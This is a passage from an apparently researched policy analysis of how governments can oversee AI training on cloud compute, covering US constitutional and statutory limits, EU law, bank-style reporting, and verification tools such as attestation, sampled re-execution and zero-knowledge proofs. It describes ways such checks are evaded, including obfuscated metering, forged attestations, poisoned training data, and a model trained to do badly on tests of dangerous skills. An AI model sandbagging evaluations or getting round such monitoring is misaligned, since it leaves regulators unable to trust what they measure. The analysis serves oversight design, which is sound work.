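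The government can get usage figures more easily because, under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, and *Chatrie* left both decisions standing. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of computing a customer bought, and the provider's logs of it, the same way, because the provider needs them for its ordinary business.

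That reason isn't quite enough. Mobile phone companies also keep records of which masts a phone has used for their own business, and in 2018 the Court protected those records anyway because they reveal so much about a person's life. Justice Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, warned that the majority's reasoning might one day cover someone's Amazon purchase history, and an Amazon Web Services bill is more or less a purchase history. Lower courts have gone the other way. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had recently denied protection to most Google search records. Chip-hour totals reveal a lot about a company's plans but very little about anyone's private life, so the government would probably win a case about them.

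Detailed power and temperature readings are a harder case. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police had searched a home by measuring the heat coming off it. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that a city searched its residents' homes when its electricity meters took readings every 15 minutes, because the readings could show what people were doing inside. The court found that search reasonable. Workload classification relies on similar inferences from readings taken every second. But homes get the strongest protection in Fourth Amendment law, and a cloud provider owns the chips and the building.

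A provider can also invoke the Fourth Amendment to protect its own records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers without first giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies submit monthly data about their hosts. A rule that required monthly data on every cloud customer would be open to the same challenge. A rule that covered only a few very large customers and let the provider object would be legally safer.

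All of this may do little to protect foreign customers, whom US rules have mostly targeted. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't stop American agents from searching a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, because he had no substantial connection to the United States. A French company that rents machines in Virginia has a stronger claim to Fourth Amendment protection than he did, but it might not succeed.

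### Whether the customer has already agreed

A provider might try to avoid these problems by putting consent to searches in its terms of service. Kerr's *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024) reports that most lower courts to consider the question thought terms of service could limit or remove a user's rights. For example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2021 that a student had given up any rights in his Wi-Fi records by accepting a college policy stating that users should not expect privacy. The US Justice Department has argued for the same view in the federal appeals courts, according to Kerr's *Just Published* in The Volokh Conspiracy.

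Kerr thinks these courts are wrong. Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government, so a contract between two private parties can't define them. A tenant who breaks a lease or a driver who breaches a car-rental agreement doesn't lose protection from police searches. Few people read online terms, and fewer understand them.

The Second Circuit moved partway towards Kerr's position in *United States v. Maher* (2024). In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the court cited his article but avoided a general rule. It held only that Google's statement that it "may" review content did not end a user's expectation of privacy against the government.

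Lu doubts that the big cloud providers' terms amount to consent, because none of the providers states there that it will monitor content for law enforcement. In one case, a federal judge found consent only where the terms made clear that the provider would actively help the police, and not where they mentioned it in passing. Providers could rewrite their terms to make this clear. A large AI customer's consent would also mean more than that of a student on a college network, because the customer's lawyers read contracts and can negotiate them.

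If private terms can't take constitutional rights away, as Kerr argues, a provider's promise of confidentiality probably can't create them either. That would weaken Lu's argument, which relies partly on such promises. Skorup, in *Tech Companies' Terms of Service Agreements Could Bring New Vitality to the Fourth Amendment*, is more hopeful about contracts. They might matter more under Justice Gorsuch's approach. He agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would ask whether the government had searched a person's own "papers or effects", and a contract that leaves ownership of the data with the customer would presumably help to show that it had.

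### Making a provider speak, or write code

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a provider can object to reporting rules on its own behalf. Courts are lenient toward laws that make a company disclose commercial information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu thinks a customer's name and payment details, and the date and size of a training run, would pass this test.

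The 2024 proposal would have required less factual information. It covered models with capabilities that "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", so somebody had to judge what a model could do and which activities were malicious, even though the provider usually can't see the model. Lu argues that such a judgement may not be purely factual, in which case courts would examine the rule more strictly. A report of workload type could be factual or closer to opinion. A provider reports a fact if it says its classifier gave a workload a score of 0.87, but is closer to giving an opinion if it says the customer is training a dangerous model.

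Lu's most ambitious claim is that ordering a cloud provider to build a way around its encryption would force it to express the opposite of its public commitment to privacy. She builds on decisions that treated the source code of encryption programs as expression, and argues that a provider's encryption also expresses that commitment. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write new software to help the FBI get past the security features of an iPhone. Apple objected that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never settled the point.

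Such an order would then need to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lu expects it to fail that test, because it would expose every customer's encrypted data in order to find a few dangerous models. The developers of those models could also evade the order by adding their own encryption.

This is the weakest part of Lu's argument. The decisions she relies on concerned academics who wanted to publish their code for others to read, and hardly anyone would read a provider's decryption tool. Lu acknowledges that several commentators don't regard purely functional code as speech. A 1994 law also requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls, which would be hard to explain if every order to build a surveillance tool were compelled speech. But that law doesn't require the companies to decrypt messages when they lack the key, so Congress hasn't yet gone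 as far as Lu fears.

### The statute that forbids volunteering

A provider that wants to cooperate must still comply with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act covers "remote computing services", which it defines as storage or processing offered to the public over a network. This definition fits cloud providers well. According to FindLaw's text of the Act, such a provider may not knowingly disclose to anyone the content it holds for customers, or disclose customer records to any governmental entity, unless an exception applies.

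The 2024 proposal would have required what the Act forbids, as Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* shortly before the comment period closed. Salgado used to run Google's dealings with law enforcement, and Litt was the top lawyer for the US Director of National Intelligence. They noted that a regulation can't override a statute, and that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal was older and more general than the 1986 Act.

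The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* made the same objection. CCIA (2024) and other trade groups asked the department to explain how its rule fit with the Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, accepted that the government could make providers keep identity records. But CDT (2024) said the Act barred providers from sending those records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena.

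The legal process required depends on the record. According to CDT, a subpoena is enough for a name, an address or a means of payment, while the internet addresses from which a customer logs in may require a court order. A subpoena can also obtain the types of service used and the length of sessions, so it may cover simple totals of chip-hours. Detailed logs of power and traffic probably require a court order. To get one, the government must show that the logs are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, which a regulator making a routine check does not have.

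The government generally needs a warrant to obtain content. The 1986 Act protects material that customers upload and material "created by means of computer processing" of those uploads. Model weights fit the quoted phrase well, since machines compute them from the training data. But this protection applies only if the provider isn't authorised to access the content for purposes other than storage and processing. A provider that rewrote its terms to let it inspect training data might therefore also weaken its customers' protection under the Act.

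Some exceptions let a provider volunteer information. It may give the police content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. An engineer who notices stolen files while repairing a server can therefore report them, but one who went looking for them can't rely on this exception. A provider may also disclose content or records in good faith when a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. CDT takes this to mean an imminent risk, so a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year doesn't obviously qualify.

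Consent is the most useful exception for AI rules. Under the November 2026 rule, the government learns about Chinese customers mainly from licence applications, and a provider can refuse to apply unless the customer consents to disclosure of the details. Many of the data centres belong to foreign companies, which the Act may not cover. A provider that builds a data centre for a single tenant could also argue that it isn't serving "the public".

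The Act also lets a provider give customer records to anyone outside government. Providers could report each customer's chip-hours to a private register that adds them up, which would catch a company that rents 450 chips from each of two providers. But if the register passed everything on to an agency, a court might well treat the register as part of the government, as the Tenth Circuit did with the clearing house in *Ackerman*.

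Foreign customers may get more protection from this statute than from the Constitution. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that it protected an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's servers in the United States. But customers may not learn that their records have been disclosed. The government can obtain the records without notifying them, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell them if notice would endanger someone or seriously harm an investigation.

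### American orders and European law

Suppose a German company trains a model on Amazon's machines in Frankfurt and a US court orders Amazon to produce the training data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. But under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign order that doesn't rest on an international agreement doesn't by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. Without another legal ground, the provider can either break the American order or risk a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

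The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it normally doesn't cover the German company's chip-hours. It does cover the names and login addresses of the company's engineers, as well as any personal data in its training data, which may contain details of millions of people. The conflict is therefore greatest for content. CDT found a smaller conflict with the 2024 proposal's two-year retention rule, because the GDPR often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use.

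The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also covers non-personal data. Cloud providers must take steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU when that would conflict with EU or national law. They must also tell the customer about a foreign request before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary. A US reporting rule that required secrecy for regulatory checks, rather than for law enforcement, could force a provider to break the duty to notify.

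Allison and Triolo recall that the CLOUD Act caused a backlash in France, and they expected foreign governments to see the 2024 proposal the same way. They also thought the proposal might help privacy activists challenge the legal arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Allison and Triolo's alternative is for developers to report to their own governments. The German company would then report under German law, which would remove much of the conflict.

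### What cloud reports could borrow from banks

Congress could remove the obstacle in the 1986 Act by passing a law that requires cloud providers to make reports. It has done this for child abuse material, and the Act contains an exception for those reports. Banks, the other obvious model, send two main kinds of report to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

A bank must file a *currency transaction report* when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1974. A *suspicious activity report* depends on the bank's judgement. Under long-standing rules, the bank files one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts.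 The report goes into a database that investigators can search, and the bank may keep the account open.

The law protects a bank from lawsuits by its customer over such a report, though courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The law also makes it a crime to tell the customer that the report exists. This secrecy stops suspects from fleeing or moving their money, but leaves an innocent customer no chance to correct a mistake.

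Banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year together with other financial businesses, or more than 12,000 a day. In a 2018 study of 19 banks, the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of them. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without ever contacting the bank, so the true share of useful reports is probably higher. Still, banks have good reason to file too many. A company that cares only about money will report whenever

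*pF* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the customer is breaking the law and that regulators would catch the company keeping quiet, *F* is the penalty for keeping quiet, and *c* is the cost of reporting.

A cloud provider that faces a $300 million penalty and spends $50,000 on each report will report any customer for whom *p* is above 1 in 6,000. If the customer would learn of the report and leave, costing the provider another $7 million, the provider will report only when *p* is above about 1 in 43. Secrecy thus makes a provider more willing to report guilty customers and far more willing to report innocent ones. An agency that received a report whenever *p* exceeded 1 in 6,000 would soon stop reading the reports carefully.

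The automatic cash report is a better model for most AI oversight. A provider could report any customer whose use passed a fixed number of chip-hours, and tell the customer it had done so. Nobody would have to judge the customer's motives, so the report would stay factual and the First Amendment objection would be weak. The provider would need to inspect only its billing records. With a high threshold, there would be a few dozen reports a year, compared with the roughly 20 million cash reports that banks and other businesses file. Congress has made it a crime to split up cash deposits to avoid a report, and it could do the same for customers who split up their rentals.

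Legal protection for the reporter would suit cloud providers too, since they fear lawsuits over mistaken suspicions. It should cover only reports made in good faith, so that a provider remains liable for a report it knows to be false. Unlike a bank, which rarely competes with its depositors, Google or Amazon might report a rival AI developer that rents its machines. Reports should go to one specialised office, because a local police force would not know how to handle them.

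Reports that are based on suspicion and kept secret permanently would do the most to confirm customers' fear of surveillance. AWS and Microsoft promise to tell customers about government demands, with legal exceptions, and they would have to use those exceptions much more often. Warning the customer would sometimes be foolish, for example when a shell company could move to another provider overnight. A law could handle such cases by delaying notice for, say, 90 days and requiring the government to ask a judge for any extension. Customers would then know that they would eventually learn of any report about them, and providers would have to write each report expecting the customer to read it.

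The table gives the likely legal position when a US agency asks a US provider that serves the public for information about an American customer who hasn't consented.

| Request | Constitutional footing | Under the 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer name | Strong: an ordinary business record and a plain fact | Subpoena; routine reports would need a new law |
| Chip-hours | Fairly strong for totals, with some doubt after *Chatrie* | Perhaps a subpoena for totals; probably a court order for detailed logs; routine reports would need a new law |
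| Workload type | Fairly strong if the provider already knows it; uncertain if the government makes the provider run a classifier or give an opinion | Probably a court order; routine reports would need a new law |
| Training data | Weak without a warrant; an order to build decryption tools would also face a First Amendment challenge of uncertain strength | Generally a warrant |

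## Proving what a workload was without revealing it

A provider can learn only a limited amount about a workload from usage metadata, and US law discourages providers from opening customer content for a regulator. The customer could supply the missing information by proving one fact about its work, such as how much computation it used, while keeping everything else secret. The legal limits on what a provider may hand over would then matter less, because the customer would be the one disclosing the information.

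The most developed hardware for this is confidential computing, which prevents the provider from reading data even while the chips are processing it. This protects a customer's data from a prying provider, but also from one that a government has told to monitor its customers. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode on Nvidia's chips disables detailed profiling and fine-grained timing because either could leak what the chip is working on. The provider therefore loses the finer counters that would help it measure and classify a workload.

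But a customer could also prove a limited fact to a regulator with the same hardware's attestation, a signed statement of which software the hardware is running.

### From a measurement to a receipt

Suppose the customer with 758 H100s wants to show that its training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, without revealing its model or data. It rents the chips in confidential mode and runs its own code on top of a small metering program. The regulator has read and approved that program and published its hash, which changes if anyone alters the program.

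When each server starts, its processor calculates a hash of the software in the protected area, including the metering program. The regulator has to trust that the chipmaker built the processor to do this correctly. The hash also describes the software only at launch, so it will still match if the approved program lets the customer later load something that interferes with the metering.

The hardware then signs the result with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The machines that Asad and Grunseid used produce two signed statements, one from the Intel processor about the software and one from the Nvidia chip about itself. The regulator sends a fresh random number with its request, and the signed answer must contain it, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. At this step the regulator must trust that the secret key has never left the hardware, because anyone with a copy could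 sign anything.

Next, the metering program writes a receipt. For ordinary training, it could count the tokens and use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The total might be about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the program would write only "below 10²⁵" on the receipt. It would sign the receipt with a key it created inside the protected area, and the attestation would show that the key belongs to the approved program. Since the chips are in about 95 servers, one program would have to collect the counts from all of them, and that program would need an attestation too.

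The regulator now trusts the program to have counted everything. This is the hardest part to guarantee, because the customer may have written its code to look smaller than it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists this as an unsolved problem because, even with trustworthy system software underneath, somebody still has to work out what the customer's code does "despite any potential obfuscation".

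Finally, the regulator checks the signatures, compares the program's hash with the approved one, and reads the claim. It never sees the weights or the training data. It relies on the chipmakers' records of which keys are genuine and on its own review of the metering program. The receipt covers only the chips that took part, so the customer could have trained something else on other machines.

An "inference only" receipt would be simpler. The approved software could be a standard inference server that cannot change a model's weights, and it could hash the weights at the start and end of the month to confirm they stayed the same. But chips that generate answers for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere would also qualify for this receipt, so a regulator would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

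Attestation could also help with the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule. An auditor could publish the hash of the code it inspected, and the provider could confirm every day that the machines were still running that version. A company that updates its recommender several times a day would need a much faster auditor, or an approved outer layer that limits what the changing code can do.

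Even a very short receipt reveals some information. If the customer sends one every month, the first month it can't claim "below 10²⁵" shows roughly when it crossed the threshold. A single receipt at the end of the run would reveal less, but it would come too late for the regulator to intervene.

### How much of this exists

The first two steps are already available commercially. Google Cloud sells confidential machines with AI chips for inference and fine-tuning, and Microsoft's Azure goes somewhat further. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure's confidential inference service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Anyone can compare the service's attestation with that policy.

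Receipts are less advanced. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looked for certificates that tie each output to the input, the model weights and the protected hardware that produced it. None of the four vendors surveyed (AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offered one. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but this only lets their own systems confirm that nobody has changed it. Ansari rates full certificates as "requires R&D", which means roughly five to ten years.

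Confidential mode now slows jobs little enough that many customers would accept it. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with the mode on and off on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Well-configured inference slowed by about 1–3%. Standard software not adapted for confidential mode slowed by 30–40%, mostly because it kept waiting for small encrypted transfers between the processor and the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found such transfers to be an important source of delay.

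Encrypting the data that the chips constantly exchange slowed training by 10–13% in 16-bit arithmetic and by 24% in one 8-bit test. If the 13% slowdown held for a whole cluster, a 90-day run would take about 102 days.

The results may not hold for training across several servers, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. In confidential mode, a chip can't send data directly to a chip in another server. The data has to pass through both servers' main processors over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second, while the network links in large AI clusters often carry about 50 for each chip. So far, the results support attestation for inference and for training on a single server, but provide little evidence about a frontier run on thousands of chips. They are still progress, since as recently as April Ansari wrote that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet support work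 spread over more than one chip.

### Re-running part of the work

A regulator could instead check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of the run. Ansari describes a scheme of this kind proposed by the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit. The chips' built-in software would save copies of the model's weights from time to time and record their hashes. Inspectors would later pick a stretch between two copies, and the developer would supply the earlier copy, the code and the data for that stretch. If repeating the training produced the later copy, that part of the account would be true.

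The repeat has to happen somewhere neither side can tamper with. Shavit suggested a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues recommend small clusters that both sides can physically secure. A small cluster would be enough, because repeating 1% of the 90-day, 758-chip run takes about 682 chip-days, which 64 chips of the same kind could finish in about 11 days. Only the verdict would leave the cluster, but the developer still has to put real weights and data into it, which is a much bigger risk than sending a receipt.

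Repeating a run exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the overhead of forcing an exactly repeatable order at 1.6–8.2% for a model of 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Developers often split each layer of a large model across several chips, and the existing settings for repeatable runs then reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%.

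A dishonest developer might also invent a history that is consistent in every part an inspector checks. Baker and colleagues say that tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run are still an unsolved problem. An independent record of what the machines sent each other would make such a history harder to invent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking without relying on the operator's processors.

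*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI, only three of which include re-running declared workloads. It classes re-running as a way to catch false declarations after the fact, so a regulator would also need another method to stop a forbidden run in progress.

### AFTUNE: a customer checks its provider

AFTUNE is a working prototype of sampled re-execution, but it lets the customer check the provider. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Trusting What You Cannot See* for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. These customers can't tell whether the provider skipped half the training, substituted a cheaper model or planted a backdoor.

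AFTUNE divides a training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. During the run, the provider hashes the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the hashes to the customer, so it can't change those numbers later without being detected. Afterward, the customer picks some blocks at random. A protected area on an ordinary processor at the provider's site repeats those blocks, compares the results with the record, and returns only a verdict, so the weights never leave the provider.

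If the provider has tampered with a share *f* of the blocks and the customer checks *n* of them, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the provider altered 10% of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one altered block. If the provider altered a single block, ten checks would have a 1% chance of finding it.

Random sampling therefore works best against cheating that affects much of the run. In calculations for a model of 8 billion parameters, checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. Poisoned data is harder to find this way. If a tenth of the training examples were malicious, checking 20% of all blocks would have only a 36% chance of revealing the poisoning, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would have a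 98% chance.

Recording the hashes slowed training by 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18–36% for an 8-billion-parameter model, depending on block size. For inference, ordinary rounding differences in the common 16-bit format are large enough to hide deliberate tampering, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which are slower.

A regulator could adopt the main idea almost unchanged. The provider or developer would first commit to a record, the regulator would then choose what to check, and the check would reveal only the verdict. The regulator would never have to hold anyone's weights, which should make the scheme easier for customers to accept.

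AFTUNE assumes that the customer and provider have opposing interests, and that the customer supplies the training data and knows what the run should look like. A regulator can't rely on the first assumption, because the customer and provider may tell the same lie. They could keep perfect records of a small run that really took place and not disclose a large one next to it, and no amount of sampling from the small run would reveal the large one.

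Storage is another obstacle. For the larger model, AFTUNE stored at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a run on a billion examples would produce about 87 petabytes of data. A developer could keep only the most recent steps, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest for their own scheme, but the regulator would then have to ask its questions during the run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

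A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them why. The developer first *commits* to its model by publishing a short fingerprint of the weights, which it can't later match to a different model. It then writes the calculation as a very large set of equations and answers random challenges about them. If the calculation is wrong anywhere, the developer will almost certainly fail a challenge. The regulator has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the chipmaker or the provider.

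A proof usually takes seconds or less to check, but producing it takes the developer far longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model of 13 billion parameters takes more than 13 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a 90-day training run would take almost 250 years to prove on the same machines.

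Proofs of inference are improving faster. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of August 2026 Attestable hadn't said which proof system it uses. A regulator would need to know that to judge how hard the proofs are to fake.

Developers can also prove only part of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks a few randomly chosen paths through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the calculation takes about six milliseconds, while a full proof takes 388 seconds. But each partial proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer that issued many of them would gradually reveal its model.

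A regulator may care more about what a finished model can do than about how the developer trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove how a finished model scored on a test, without proving anything about its training. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The test could measure, for example, how well the model refuses dangerous requests. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, regardless of how long the training had taken.

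The weights stay secret, but the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which many developers also keep secret. The proof also can't show that the developer serves the same model to the public, or that it didn't train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Proofs of inference have a related gap. Kimpson and colleagues note that a "hollow" model, which only stands in for the real one, can pass them using little compute.

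Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs about frontier training are possible within about three years. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a whole run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their design avoids most of that cost by proving only the steps an auditor picks, and by checking the results the chips produced instead of repeating the calculation in a form that suits the proof. They estimate the extra cost to the developer at 2–10%.

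That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they list thirteen remaining problems. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Frontier developers rely heavily on both.

### Governance functions built into chips

The metering program in the earlier example has to monitor the customer's code from inside the same machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the monitoring to a separate *guarantee processor*. This processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and sit between the chip and everything else, so it could monitor all the data and instructions that go in or out of the chip.

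The processors in a cluster would combine their records and sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" (floating-point operations), without giving the exact figure. If anyone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the keys that sign such claims and could destroy the chip. Owners could use the device only to prove such claims, but governments could also require it to enforce rules, for instance by halting a training run that has no licence. That would give governments far more power over a customer's work than any report does.

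Everyone involved would have to trust the design, the factory and the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be public and the supply chain open to inspection. They say that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, and another four years before enough chips have them. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much speed would be lost by passing all of a chip's data through a second processor.

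An early version could use existing parts, with a modified network card as the guarantee processor and locks, seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. That version seems much more likely to be ready in time for the rules governments are writing now. But even the finished device couldn't determine a customer's purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for weaknesses in software looks the same on the chip whether the customer means to repair them or exploit them.

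| Method | What it can prove | Cost to the developer | Readiness | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested confidential computing | Which software started; with a metering program, limits on its use | 1–3% for inference and 10–13% for 16-bit training on one server; unmeasured across servers | Attestation is on sale; receipts need research | Software version, number of chips, timing |
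| Re-running samples in a trusted cluster | That the sampled parts of a declared run happened as described | 11–36% in AFTUNE's language-model tests | Prototype for fine-tuning; jointly trusted clusters still to be built | Weights and data, if the cluster isn't secure |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation or test score is correct for a committed model | About 1,000 times the work for a light fine-tuning step | Demonstrated on models of up to about 31 billion parameters | Sometimes the architecture |
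| Functions built into chips | Total computation, training methods, compliance with set rules | Unknown | Several years of development, then years of replacing chips | Little beyond the agreed claim, if the design is sound |

### When the operator is the suspect

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use somebody else's machines safely. The customer chose the provider because it thought the company was basically honest, but it fears a curious employee or a break-in through the provider's software. Physical access by the operator has weakened this kind of hardware before, and Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze.

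When the regulator suspects only the customer, it can rely heavily on an attestation from ordinary commercial hardware. A customer who rents chips over the internet has no physical access to them, and an honest provider keeps everyone else away from them.

It matters much more when the regulator suspects the provider, which has the machines in its own building and can work on them in private for as long as it likes. If the provider extracted one signing key, it could produce attestations for software that never ran. The regulator would probably be worse off than with no attestation, because it would be less likely to question a forged attestation than an unsupported report. AFTUNE has the same weakness because its protected area sits on the provider's premises, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on that area out of their analysis. Moving the re-runs to a cluster that the regulator helps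 to guard would remove the weakness, but developers would have to let their weights leave the provider's building.

A company that trains on its own machines is the hardest case because it is both the customer and the operator. It writes the code, holds the chips and would benefit from lying about the workload. Zero-knowledge proofs would still work here, since they don't depend on who owns the hardware, but for now they are far too slow for a frontier training run. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as an inspector can find evidence of a break-in. A regulator that accepts attestations from a company it distrusts would therefore have to send inspectors to examine the machines.

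## How providers mislead regulators or avoid knowing

An inspector might learn that a laboratory in Shanghai has been using 900 H100s in a Malaysian data centre whose records name only a Singapore company as the customer. The inspector can't tell from the records alone whether the provider was careless or lied. Better procedures would fix carelessness, but a provider that lies will probably keep lying until someone checks its figures against other evidence.

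### Five kinds of failure

The most innocent explanation is that staff were careless. They accepted a registration certificate and didn't ask who owned the Singapore company, because checks take time and an impatient customer can rent elsewhere. The only evidence left is a file with little in it. If the files on small customers contain just as little, probably nobody was protecting this customer in particular. Because carelessness involves no intent, a regulator can punish it only if the law requires the check itself.

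Deliberate ignorance also leaves little written evidence, because people who decide not to know something rarely record that they suspected it. Someone at the data centre suspects the truth, but a manager decides not to ask because the answer might lose the provider a large customer. Investigators would look for inconsistent conduct, such as questioning small customers closely and the biggest one hardly at all, or ceasing to keep a log soon after an engineer raises a concern. They would then have to show that somebody suspected the truth.

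A provider that falsifies its records knows about the laboratory and hides it, usually because the truth would bring a penalty or cut off its supply of chips. False records leave more evidence than silence does, because they can contradict electricity bills, bank payments and customs declarations that the provider doesn't control. But a contradiction doesn't prove that the provider lied, since it may have recorded a customer's lie in good faith, or a clerk may have typed the wrong number.

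Singapore has been prosecuting people for alleged false statements in the server trade since February 2025. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). In November it charged a fifth person and two more companies (*Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged*, 2026). The alleged victims are server suppliers, not regulators.

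Sometimes the provider and the customer agree on a false story because both profit from the deal. This collusion is hard to notice because their records match and the customer confirms the provider's account when an inspector asks. Once noticed, though, it is easier to prove than deliberate ignorance, since two companies can't agree on a lie without communicating, and side payments are hard to explain as mistakes. US prosecutors have alleged collusion in the hardware trade. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports their allegation that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with a Southeast Asian company and a "rotating cast" of brokers to divert AI servers.

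A developer that trains models in its own data centres doesn't need a partner to mislead a regulator. It sends no invoice and has no customer who could contradict it. It may want to keep a large training run secret from rivals, or to avoid the duties that come with crossing a threshold. Outsiders might notice its power use, or an employee might talk. Even then, the developer could say that it read the rule in good faith if it had counted months of reinforcement learning as inference, or one long run as several short ones.

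Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that false self-reporting can go undetected for years. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. It had little defence, because such software could hardly have been written by accident. A developer that had stretched the definition of a training run would have a much better defence.

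### Confidentiality as a reason and as cover

If the inspector asks for a customer's network logs, the Malaysian data centre may refuse and cite the confidentiality clause in its contract. The inspector may not be able to tell from the refusal whether the data centre is protecting an innocent customer or itself.

A refusal is generally more suspicious when the regulator's request was narrow. In an invented example, a regulator asks 100 providers, ten of which are hiding something, to open a customer's records. Nine of those ten refuse, but so do 54 of the 90 honest ones, so only 9 of the 63 refusals (14%) come from providers with something to hide. If the regulator asks instead for just the number of chips and the monthly chip-hours, perhaps the same nine refuse but only five honest providers do. Then 9 of the 14 refusals (64%) come from providers with something to hide. Agreement to a narrow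 request still isn't reassuring, because a dishonest provider can hand over false totals.

The regulator can also ask the provider to seek the customer's consent. If the customer agrees and the provider still refuses, the provider can't be acting for that customer's sake. It might still have legitimate reasons, such as protecting the building's security or the data of other customers on the same network. This test fails when the provider and customer are colluding, because the customer will refuse as well.

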